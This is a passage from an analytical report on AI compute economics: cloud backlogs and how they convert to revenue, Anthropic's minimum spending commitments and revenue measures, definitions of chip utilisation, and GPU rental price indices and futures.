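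Microsoft said on its July call that the amount due within a year was 37 per cent higher in June 2026 than in June 2025. The percentage due within a year fell because the amount due later grew faster, by 112 per cent, so the lower percentage is not in itself a sign of slowing business. An analyst forecasting next year's revenue should therefore follow the dollar amount due within a year, and use the percentage to judge how much of the headline backlog is irrelevant to that forecast.

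Google's backlog converts to revenue at a similar pace. MZ reports that Alphabet expected in June to recognise just over half of its $519.5 billion backlog, nearly all of it Google Cloud's, within 24 months. That averages about $130 billion a year, against a Google Cloud run-rate of $99 billion. Google can reach that average only if enough data centres open on time, because most of the revenue depends on customers having capacity to use.

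Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's capex forecast and pushed some of its revenue into 2027. A backlog can turn into revenue slowly because the seller lacks the capacity to deliver, even if customers are eager to start.

### Prepayment

When a customer pays before receiving a service, the seller records the cash as deferred revenue (also called unearned revenue). If deferred revenue rises along with the backlog, customers are paying for some of that backlog in advance. The cloud companies' deferred revenue has not risen along with their backlogs.

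Amazon had $24.9 billion of deferred revenue, including Prime memberships, in June 2026, according to MZ. Even if all of it were for AWS, it would cover 5 per cent of the $496 billion backlog. Deferred revenue was slightly lower than in December, though the backlog had doubled since then.

Deferred revenue in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which included Azure, rose 6.6 per cent to $14.9 billion in the year to June, while the company's backlog rose 84 per cent to $678 billion. MZ calculates that Microsoft had $45 of commitments for every dollar of cash received. That overstates the gap, because the backlog also covers Office and other products outside the segment. Growth rates are more informative. Deferred revenue grew 14.6 per cent in the segment that sells Office, more than twice as fast as in Intelligent Cloud, which has the AI contracts. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion,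 equal to about 91 days of OpenAI's payments at the year's average rate.

Cloud customers normally pay as they use the service, so a lack of prepayment is weak evidence that they intend to back out. It does show that cloud companies must fund the data centres before collecting from customers.

Oracle has gone furthest in changing that arrangement. It said in March 2026 that for most of the equipment in its latest large AI contracts, customers would either pay in advance or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. It didn't expect to raise extra money to fulfil those contracts.

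Customer-supplied chips make backlogs harder to compare. Servers made up 67 per cent of the cost of the $4.5 million rack described earlier. If a contract's price is proportional to the cost of the equipment the cloud company provides, hosting a customer's own rack would add a third as much to Oracle's backlog as renting out an identical rack, for the same amount of computing. As long as the customer keeps control of the chips, their value appears in the customer's capex rather than Oracle's backlog. A switch to customer-supplied chips can therefore slow Oracle's backlog growth even when its customers' demand for computing keeps growing at the same rate.

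### Concentration

Microsoft gives the clearest figures on how much of the cloud backlog depends on AI labs. Its backlog grew 84 per cent in the year to June 2026, or 25 per cent excluding OpenAI.

These two rates put a lower limit on OpenAI's part. Microsoft's backlog grew by $310 billion, from $368 billion in June 2025 to $678 billion in June 2026. If none of the 2025 backlog was OpenAI's, other customers' commitments grew by 25 per cent of $368 billion, or $92 billion, and OpenAI added the remaining $218 billion. If OpenAI already had commitments in 2025, the other customers started from a smaller base and added less than $92 billion, so OpenAI added more than $218 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least 70 per cent of the growth and at least 32 per cent of the June 2026 backlog. By comparison, all the AI labs together supplied little more than a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue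 that year.

Growth without OpenAI was still a respectable 25 per cent, close to the 27 per cent growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue. Microsoft also said that customers other than AI labs accounted for all of the $51 billion increase between March and June 2026.

For Amazon, the calculation has to start with Anthropic's figures. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19 per cent of Amazon's September backlog. Excluding it from the June backlog reduces the year's growth from 154 per cent to 98 per cent, assuming that Anthropic had no large commitment a year earlier. Also excluding OpenAI's contracts would reduce growth further.

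MZ argues that Google has the most serious concentration and that its backlog depends on a single customer, which the filing doesn't name. The customer is presumably Anthropic, whose own filing supports only part of that claim. Anthropic's original minimum of $114.5 billion was 22 per cent of Google Cloud's June backlog. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity. If all of that spending went to Google and was already in the backlog, Anthropic's share would be about half.

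However, the extra TPU capacity arrives between 2028 and 2031, so it can't account for much of the $260 billion that Alphabet expects to recognise by mid-2028. Anthropic's minimum spending, if spread evenly over the contract, comes to about $33 billion in two years. Unless Anthropic spends far more than its minimum early on, most of Google's near-term backlog comes from other customers.

Adding companies' backlogs together can also count the same demand twice. Microsoft rents some of its AI capacity from neoclouds. If it signs a $10 billion contract for a neocloud's capacity and uses that capacity to fulfil a $12 billion contract with a lab, the two companies' backlogs total $22 billion, though the lab has promised to spend only $12 billion.

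### Changes of definition and wording

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet began including contracts with an expected term of one year or less in its backlog. MZ points out that this added to the backlog and that Alphabet didn't say by how much. Growth rates measured across the change are therefore too high. The short contracts also raise the share of the backlog that converts quickly to revenue, so Google's conversion rate isn't strictly comparable with its earlier figures.

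A quarter earlier, in its filing for December 2025, Microsoft warned for the first time that estimating backlog can involve judging the "potential renegotiation of commitments" and variable consideration, the part of a contract's price that depends on future events. MZ takes this to mean that Microsoft isn't sure how much customers will use or whether the contracts will survive in their present form. OpenAI's extra $250 billion entered the backlog in the same quarter.

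Variable consideration covers any part of a price that depends on future events, including volume discounts and credits for poor service, so the term is broader than MZ's reading suggests. Microsoft told investors on its October 2025 call that the average duration was two years, before the December filing in which MZ says such a figure first appeared. MZ's dating makes the changes look more abrupt.

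Amazon and Alphabet changed how they describe their backlogs in the same period. Amazon's filing now allows for revenue arriving "beyond the original contractual duration and commitment", and Alphabet's lists contract duration among the factors that affect when it recognises revenue. MZ suspects that both companies are anxious about the same thing. A more mundane explanation may be that each had just signed contracts far larger and longer than its old wording was written for, and its lawyers and auditors wanted the description to fit. The new wording confirms that customers and cloud companies can renegotiate these contracts, as MZ's account of ordinary cloud deals already suggests, but it isn't evidence that they have started to.

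### What Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), amended in November, describes these contracts from the buyer's side. The terms are stricter than those MZ used to negotiate.

| Supplier | Minimum | Runs until | If Anthropic uses less | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | It pays the difference | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
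| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | It pays the difference | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | It still owes the minimum | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

The three minimums come to $276.2 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic owes them "regardless of actual usage", subject to some adjustments. This is strong evidence that the labs' commitments are more than statements of intent. Anthropic can't lower these payments just by using less, but it could run out of money and fail to pay, or the parties could agree to change the terms.

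Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and Zinner reports that the monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, the last contract would end around the end of June 2027. Nine months at the full rate would cost about $28 billion, so less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion is guaranteed.

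### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

The press has reported at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments. The table of obligations in the first version of the prospectus had no totals, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and included different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the 2 November amendment |
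| $389.9 billion | The minimums in the October filing, when Google's was $114.5 billion, plus the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX |
| $475 billion | The $389.9 billion plus other cloud contracts, including those with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus deals to lease chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the 2 November amendment |
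| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the 10 November amendment |

The first two totals reconcile exactly. Subtracting SpaceX's $120.5 billion from $389.9 billion leaves $269.4 billion, and adding the $6.8 billion increase in Google's minimum between the two filings gives $276.2 billion. Kahn reported the $389.9 billion as the minimum Anthropic had pledged, but nearly a third of it was the maximum for SpaceX, most of which either side can cancel.

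*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the $895.4 billion figure, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest, $900.9 billion. Press reports omit the sizes of many leases, so we can't reconstruct either the $750 billion total or the company's own from the contracts they describe. The $895.4 billion excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of extra TPU capacity because the amount depends on delivery and prices. If the latest total excludes it too, Anthropic expects to spend more than $1 trillion under existing agreements.

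The $276.2 billion figure is the most useful one to compare with cloud backlogs, because the larger totals include chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom and capacity from smaller suppliers. Those don't belong in the backlog of Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

The latest amendment also shows when payments are due, so it offers another check on MZ's description of the contracts as paying out mainly at the end.

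| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's yearly bill rises by about two-thirds after the first year and is much lower, on average, after 2030. The spending is somewhat back-loaded, but far less than if it grew by 61 per cent a year until a contract ended. The table covers all suppliers, so spending under the Amazon contract alone could follow a different path.

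In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considered possible. If it still does, it should be able to use most of what it has promised to buy. But it signed its current agreements with Google and Amazon after he said this.

Even a firm minimum guarantees only that the customer will pay. If Anthropic used $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036 and paid the remaining $30 billion as a shortfall, all $110 billion of the backlog would become revenue. Anthropic would still have left more than a quarter of the computing it paid for unused.

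## Measuring utilisation and the rental price of computing

Utilisation is the share of available computing capacity in use, but companies that publish a percentage rarely explain what "in use" means. Amazon, for example, could count capacity as in use even if Anthropic paid for it and left it idle. Rental prices are a separate check because customers bid them up when capacity is scarce.

### One cluster, four percentages

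Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 AI chips at a site with a 20-megawatt power supply. Customers rent 9,500 of the chips. On average, 7,000 are running a program at any moment, and these perform 40 per cent of the operations per second listed on their specification sheet. The site draws an average of 16 megawatts.

| Meaning of utilisation | Calculation | Result | What can raise it without more useful work |
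|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips rented | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 | 95% | Customers keep chips they don't currently need |
| Share of time busy | 7,000 ÷ 10,000 | 70% | Programs occupy a chip while waiting for data |
| Share of theoretical speed | Operations performed ÷ maximum, while busy | 40% | Programs repeat calculations |
| Share of power drawn | 16 ÷ 20 megawatts | 80% | Idle chips still use electricity |

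The power figure assumes that each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts when busy and two-thirds of a kilowatt when idle. At those rates, the busy chips use 14 megawatts and the idle ones use 2.

Customers use 28 per cent of the cluster's theoretical computing power, which is the busy share (70 per cent) multiplied by the speed share (40 per cent). Multiplying all four percentages gives 21 per cent, but this counts unrented chips twice, because the 70 per cent already treats them as idle. No large program gets near the theoretical maximum, so the other 72 per cent is not all available to sell. A speed share of 40 per cent is respectable, given that Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

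The rented share matters most for the cloud company's revenue, and the busy share best reflects what users are doing. The speed share mainly reflects engineering. If better software raised it from 40 to 50 per cent, the same chips would do 25 per cent more work, and customers might rent fewer of them.

A shortage can widen the gap between the rented and busy shares. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that customers were refusing to give up on-demand chips, which they could return at any time. Paying for idle chips is sensible if a customer expects to need them next month and doubts it could get them again. The rented share could therefore reach 100 per cent while the busy share was falling.

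### What companies disclose, and electricity as a check

Oracle, one of the few companies to give a figure, ran its AI chips at 97.9 per cent usage in the quarter to August 2026, according to Thoelcke (2026) in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. This is presumably the share of installed chips that customers were renting, since keeping a whole fleet busy 97.9 per cent of the time would be very hard and reaching that share of theoretical speed would be impossible. If so, it corresponds to the 95 per cent in the example, and the other three figures remain unknown for Oracle.

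Utilisation isn't part of a company's accounts, so auditors don't check it. Most figures for the speed share come from AI labs' technical papers, and each describes a single training run that the lab had spent months preparing. These figures are a poor guide to a fleet of chips that also serves chatbots and runs small experiments.

Electricity use is harder to exaggerate because utilities meter it, but it is an imprecise measure of chip use. If the average number of busy chips in the example fell by 29 per cent, from 7,000 to 5,000, the site's power draw would fall by only 17 per cent, from 16 megawatts to 13.3. A meter also cannot distinguish a chip serving a paying customer from one repeating a failed training run.

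National and world electricity totals are even cruder measures. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, but this includes data centres that do no AI work. The estimate also relies heavily on server counts and assumptions about how hard the servers run, so using it to check utilisation would be circular.

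### How the rental indices work

During a shortage, neither utilisation figures nor chip sales reflect changes in demand. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually fix their on-demand price and let utilisation vary, changing the price only when they have too many idle chips or none. If a provider has 100 chips and demand rises from 80 to 90, utilisation rises from 80% to 90%. If demand rises from 100 to 130, utilisation stays at 100% and only the price can reflect the increase, perhaps after a delay.

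Most customers rent under contracts of at least six months, at prices they negotiate privately. SemiAnalysis therefore asks more than 100 buyers and sellers each month what a one-year H100 contract costs, and publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against actual deals, including some that it arranges. The survey is probably the best public source on the contract market, though SemiAnalysis has business relationships with many of the firms it surveys.

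Ornn, a company that publishes computing prices, bases its index only on completed rentals at spot prices, meaning prices for immediate use (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Customers actually paid these prices, but the index excludes the multi-year contracts on which the AI labs spend most of their money.

Silicon Data publishes daily prices for several chips. *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says that the company gathers prices from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals and converts them to a standard hourly rate. Such conversions require judgement about the value of faster networking or a better location. CF Benchmarks avoids some of that judgement by automatically collecting advertised on-demand prices, but customers may not be paying those prices.

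These choices produce large differences. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the prices of completed rentals with advertised prices in the same week of October. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from a little-known publisher, sorts providers into three tiers and gives a separate H100 price for each. Tunguz (2026) followed Ornn's index for the B200, a newer chip, in March and April 2026. At that time, SemiAnalysis was hearing that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's spot capacity.

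| Comparison | Lower price per hour | Higher price per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2026: completed or advertised | $2.74 | $3.53 | 1.3 |
| H100, October 2025: one-year contract or on-demand | $1.70 | $2.60 | 1.5 |
| H100, 5 May 2026: cheapest or dearest tier of provider | $2.57 | $6.88 | 2.7 |
| B200, spring 2026: Ornn's index or Amazon spot | $2.31–4.95 | $14 | 2.8–6.1 |

The gaps can compound. An advertised on-demand price at a hyperscaler differs from a negotiated one-year contract price at a neocloud in all three of the ways listed for the H100. One tracker can therefore report a price several times higher than another's, and both can be correct.

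The payback estimate from Carpinelli and colleagues also depends on the choice of price. They used quoted prices equivalent to about $10.50 to $16 per chip per hour. At the highest price Tunguz recorded, $4.95 for the similar B200, their rack of 72 chips would earn $3.1 million a year if fully rented. Ignoring running costs, it would take about 17 months to recover the rack's $4.5 million cost, compared with five to eight months at the quoted prices.

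### The price of an H100 from late 2025

| Date | Price per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | One-year contracts |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | One-year contracts |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | One-year contracts |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | One-year contracts |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 | Ornn's spot index |
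| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |

The contract prices come from the history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The much-quoted rise from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or 38 per cent, is the change in the middle of the range. Even in March, a quarter of the market was paying $2.00 or less.

Over the same months, SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and it excludes any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. Those rules make the index stable, but it did not reflect the shortage.

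LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) gives the May figure as a record and says the price then fell by 3 to 9 per cent. The October price, which may come from a different index, was within that range after rising 4.6 per cent in 30 days. So spot prices seem to have stayed high and changed little overall between late spring and mid-October.

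Thoelcke reports that the neocloud CoreWeave's prices for H100-generation and older chips rose 30 to 50 per cent in the third quarter from the previous quarter. Contract prices may have been catching up with spot prices. Tunguz estimates that contract prices follow spot prices by about 90 days, in which case the increases partly reflect the spring shortage.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest reading, from 28 November. It reported that H100 prices had risen again that week and put the B200 at $9.52. The B200 price is nearly double Ornn's April figure, but the two can't safely be compared because one is an "implied" price and the other is an index of completed rentals.

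### Why rent on an old chip is good evidence

An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Suppose a B200 does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $6. A customer who can get either should pay no more than $2 for the H100. If customers are paying $2.35, either they can't get enough B200s or their work suits the H100. SemiAnalysis says some training does suit the H100. But rents for the H100 generation rose, although before late 2025 most of the industry had expected them to fall sharply as newer chips arrived.

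Renewals are particularly convincing evidence of demand, because the customer has already used the equipment and knows what it is worth. Oracle renewed expiring capacity at a 20 per cent premium, according to Thoelcke. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

Tunguz reads the April figures differently, as a sign that older chips are losing value. The gap in rental price between the B200 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, had widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. But the H200 lost value only relative to the B200. Tunguz gives its price as $3.15 an hour in late April, and FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) reports the same index at $3.47 to $3.78 in mid-June, a rise of 10 to 20 per cent.

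Second-hand prices also suggest that older chips have kept their value. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists refurbished H100 servers at $30,750 per chip, 76 per cent of the price of new ones. These are asking prices, and sellers may accept less. At $2.74 an hour, a chip needs about 15 months of uninterrupted rental to earn $30,750, and longer after paying for power and space, so anyone buying at that price must expect strong rents for some time.

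Falling rents are much weaker evidence of falling demand. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts fell 44 per cent between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, while AI use grew greatly. Supply also grew, and newer chips did the same work more cheaply.

Rising rents can also mislead, especially when few chips are available. Suppose 98,000 of 100,000 chips are on contracts at $1.70, and the other 2,000 are rented this month at $2.94. A spot index would be 73 per cent above the contract rate, but the average customer would pay $1.72. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 chips had none available, so a few desperate buyers could have raised the spot price sharply.

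Some of the increase came from the supply side. When memory prices soared in January, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Those delays and cancellations would raise rents even without new demand. They can't be the main explanation, since the number of chips in use was growing quickly at the same time, but they mean that the 38 per cent rise in rent doesn't measure demand alone.

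Tunguz also found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. A launch can cause a rush for chips, but labs release models so often that almost any price jump will have a launch near it. Tunguz acknowledges that supply shocks matter too. A price that more than doubles in six weeks, as the B200's did, is a poor measure of lasting demand, and a three-month average would be safer.

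### What futures would add

A futures contract fixes a price today for settlement later. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out plans for futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, which is the use of one chip for an average month, and buyers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months. The two sides settle the difference in cash, and no chips change hands.

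Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s in January and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.70. If the index settles at $3.20, the company receives $365,000 (1,000 × 730 × $0.50). That covers the whole increase in its costs if its own rent also rose by 50 cents, but less than two-thirds of the $584,000 increase if its rent rose by 80 cents. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) points out that such mismatches are likely because rents vary by chip, location and contract terms.

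A forward curve, which lists prices for each future month, would be useful for measuring demand. It would show what traders with money at stake expect an H100 to rent for in 2028, which would be more informative than a chief executive's optimistic statements. Silicon Data already publishes estimated curves, but they come mostly from a model because there is no liquid market.

Even in a liquid market, futures prices for computing would reflect more than expected rents. If oil for delivery next year costs far more than oil today, traders buy oil, store it and sell it forward, which narrows the gap. Computing time can't be stored, so prices for different months can drift apart. They also depend on who most wants protection. If data-centre owners and their lenders are more eager to lock in rents than AI companies are, futures prices will tend to sit below expected rents. A falling curve could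 then look like a forecast of oversupply when it partly reflects what owners and lenders pay to insure against lower rents.

Traders could also try to manipulate the index. A trader with 10,000 of CME's contracts would gain $73,000 for every cent the index rose. Renting 64 chips for a month at $1 an hour above the market price would cost an extra $47,000, so the scheme would be profitable if it raised the index by even a cent. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, asked the industry about susceptibility to manipulation, among other questions, in August. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

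CME had hoped to start trading on 5 October, but the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Ornn and CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange are planning futures on Ornn's index. Trading in contracts on both indices would at least show whether traders think the two measure the same thing.

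### What "sold out" means

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2026 that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028. The value of these claims as evidence of current demand depends first on the length of the contracts. A company that rented out all its chips for five years in 2024 is sold out until 2029, even if no customer has asked for more since. Amazon's cloud contracts had an average of 6.4 years left in June, so little of its capacity is likely to be free next year.

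Construction delays, including those that lowered Microsoft's capex forecast, complicate the claim further because they can create a shortage with no change in what users want. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all capacity due to open before August or September. If a fully booked site opens six months late, its owner stays sold out during the delay, though the site serves nobody. Customers who need chips in the meantime look elsewhere, which makes other providers sell out too.

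SemiAnalysis heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting them. The original provider counts these chips as sold, although the tenant evidently had some to spare. Whether this is a bad sign depends on the price. A tenant who pays $1.70 and sublets at $2.70 is profiting from a shortage, while one who sublets at a loss has rented too much. Sublet prices would therefore be a useful indicator, but nobody seems to publish them separately.

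The television presenter Jim Cramer relayed an even stronger claim from Intrator, that CoreWeave was "10 times oversubscribed for 2027". Customers can ask several providers for the same capacity, just as they can duplicate chip orders. If every customer asked five providers of equal size for all the chips it needed, and each provider was ten times oversubscribed, real demand would be twice the available capacity. If every customer asked ten such providers, there would be no shortage. CoreWeave was also preparing to borrow at least $4 billion, which gave it a strong incentive to advertise its waiting list.

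The higher prices at CoreWeave and Oracle are better evidence than either claim. If requests were duplicated and there were no real shortage, a provider would struggle to charge existing customers 20 per cent more for old chips. The shortage in late 2026 therefore looks real, though its size is unknown.

It also isn't universal. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is building a 200-megawatt AI data centre. According to Second Order by TKN, it has signed one customer, for about 20 megawatts, and still needs tenants for the rest. A new site without a big AI lab as its anchor tenant may fare very differently from CoreWeave.

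### Forecasts of oversupply

People who forecast a glut often confuse different predictions. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said in November that data-centre spending up to 2030 might come to $3 trillion or $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion her firm had projected. She was forecasting less construction, which would make a glut less likely if demand stayed the same. Thoelcke rightly sees no contradiction between Link's forecast and providers being sold out.

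FutureSearch expects newer chips to pull down the H200's rental price by January 2027, while strong and erratic demand pushes it up. The price could fall a long way even if every chip stayed in use, as the H100's did between 2023 and 2025.

A true glut means more capacity than customers want at prices that cover its cost. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that investors seemed to expect one, since neoclouds' shares were cheap even as the rents they charged rose. In November CoreWeave's shares were still down 23 per cent for the year and Oracle's 34 per cent, though debt worries could explain much of that. SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and so far it has been right.

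SemiAnalysis's reasoning, however, also suggests how a glut could develop. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so customers will barely cut back when rents rise. It adds that rising rents lead neoclouds to order more hardware before prices rise again, which tightens supply further. But this tightening lasts only until the hardware arrives, and the capacity that neoclouds order at 2026 rents will open at roughly the same time, in 2027 and 2028.

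If customers barely respond to higher prices, they may barely respond to lower ones either. Suppose a 10 per cent price cut raises the amount of computing they rent by only about 2 per cent. If capacity is a tenth more than they want at the current price, rents have to fall by 38 per cent before customers take all of it. On those assumptions, the rent for an H100 would drop from $2.74 to $1.70, the one-year contract price in October 2025.

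## Measuring what users buy: software revenue, tokens and adoption

How far rents could fall in 2027 depends on how much more people and businesses spend on AI by then. Since October 2026, outsiders have been able to follow a large part of that spending in Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier.

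### Revenue, run-rate and contracts

Anthropic reports its sales as recognised revenue (earned by delivering a service), run-rate revenue, and contracted revenue (its backlog).

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $33.2 billion | January to September 2026 |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 |
| Contracted revenue | $13.8 billion | 30 September 2026 |

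Anthropic calculates its $81 billion run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month's subscription fees by 12, then adding the two (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). According to Sacra, usage fees made up 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months. If October had the same mix, customers paid about $4.9 billion for usage in four weeks and $1.4 billion for a month of subscriptions. An extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks would have added $1.3 billion to the run-rate.

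A 28-day window always contains four weekends, which makes it steadier than a calendar month, but it can miss holidays. If business customers stop work for ten weekdays a year and none of them falls in the window, multiplying by 13 overstates a year's usage fees by about 4 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) points out that the calculation also relies on internal data that no outsider has verified.

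Earlier run-rates can now be checked against the accounts.

| Run-rate | Nearest quarter's revenue, times four |
|---|---|
| End of 2025: about $9 billion | Fourth quarter of 2025: $8.2 billion |
| May 2026: $47 billion | Second quarter of 2026: $46.2 billion |
| 31 October 2026: $81 billion | Third quarter of 2026: $67.8 billion |

The numbers in Anthropic's prospectus match the $47 billion it had announced. Some people had dismissed that figure as a boast, but the programmer Willison (2026) replied that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that the real numbers would be in the prospectus anyway. October's figure differs more from its quarter's because the middle of the 28-day window falls two months after the middle of the quarter.

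Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so it rose 14 per cent in October, after rising only about 9 per cent between July and the end of September. One strong month is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic warns that growth in the run-rate will slow, possibly sharply.

The more common mistake is to read a run-rate as a year's revenue. Anthropic's run-rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 was about twice its revenue for that year. It was also far too low as a forecast for 2026, since the company had $33.2 billion in revenue in the next nine months.

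Contracted revenue is the least useful of the three here, because it leaves out most usage fees. At October's pace, $13.8 billion is about nine weeks of sales.

### Sales through a cloud partner

Many businesses buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and a $25 cost, which is gross accounting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses net accounting for some partner sales, counting only its own share, which would be $75 in this example.

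US rules permit both gross and net accounting, depending on the lab's role. The lab is a principal if it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and an agent if it supplies the service to a seller who has that control and responsibility. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic records the partners' cut as a sales and marketing cost. Profit in dollars is therefore the same under either method, but the profit margin is lower under gross accounting.

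A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. That would reduce the October run-rate to between $73 billion and $76 billion. If cloud companies do keep about a quarter of the sales they handle, 24 to 40 per cent of Anthropic's sales go through them.

Gross revenue is the better measure of final demand because it records what the customer paid. OpenAI's net figures slightly understate what people spend on its models. Net revenue is better for judging how much a lab has left to spend on computing, and for adding up the revenue of labs and cloud companies without counting the $25 twice.

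### Who pays Anthropic, and how easily they could stop

Rijo reports that at the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each paid over $100,000 in the previous 12 months, including more than 1,900 that had paid over $1 million and about 250 that had paid over $10 million. These 11,900 or so customers paid $26.1 billion in total, or 74 per cent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 each, close to the $240 that a $20 monthly plan costs over a year.

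A year earlier, Anthropic had just over 950 customers spending more than $100,000. The increase of 11,000 since then includes existing customers that crossed that threshold, for example by raising their spending from $20,000 to $200,000. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 per cent suggests that many customers did this. If that figure compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, existing customers from a year earlier paid about $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's $17.0 billion.

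Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue over the first nine months, but only 21 per cent in the third quarter. If they were the same five throughout, their share in the first half was about 29 per cent. Anthropic is depending less on them, though they still paid it about $3.6 billion in the quarter. Any that resell Claude inside their own software, as Cursor does, are suppliers themselves, so their payments don't directly measure final demand.

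Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to stronger models from rivals, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. October's run-rate supports that expectation. When a customer switches labs, the first lab's revenue falls but total demand for AI doesn't change, so one lab's accounts can't be used to measure demand across the whole market.

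Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It may cut these customers off and lose their revenue, even though they wanted the service.

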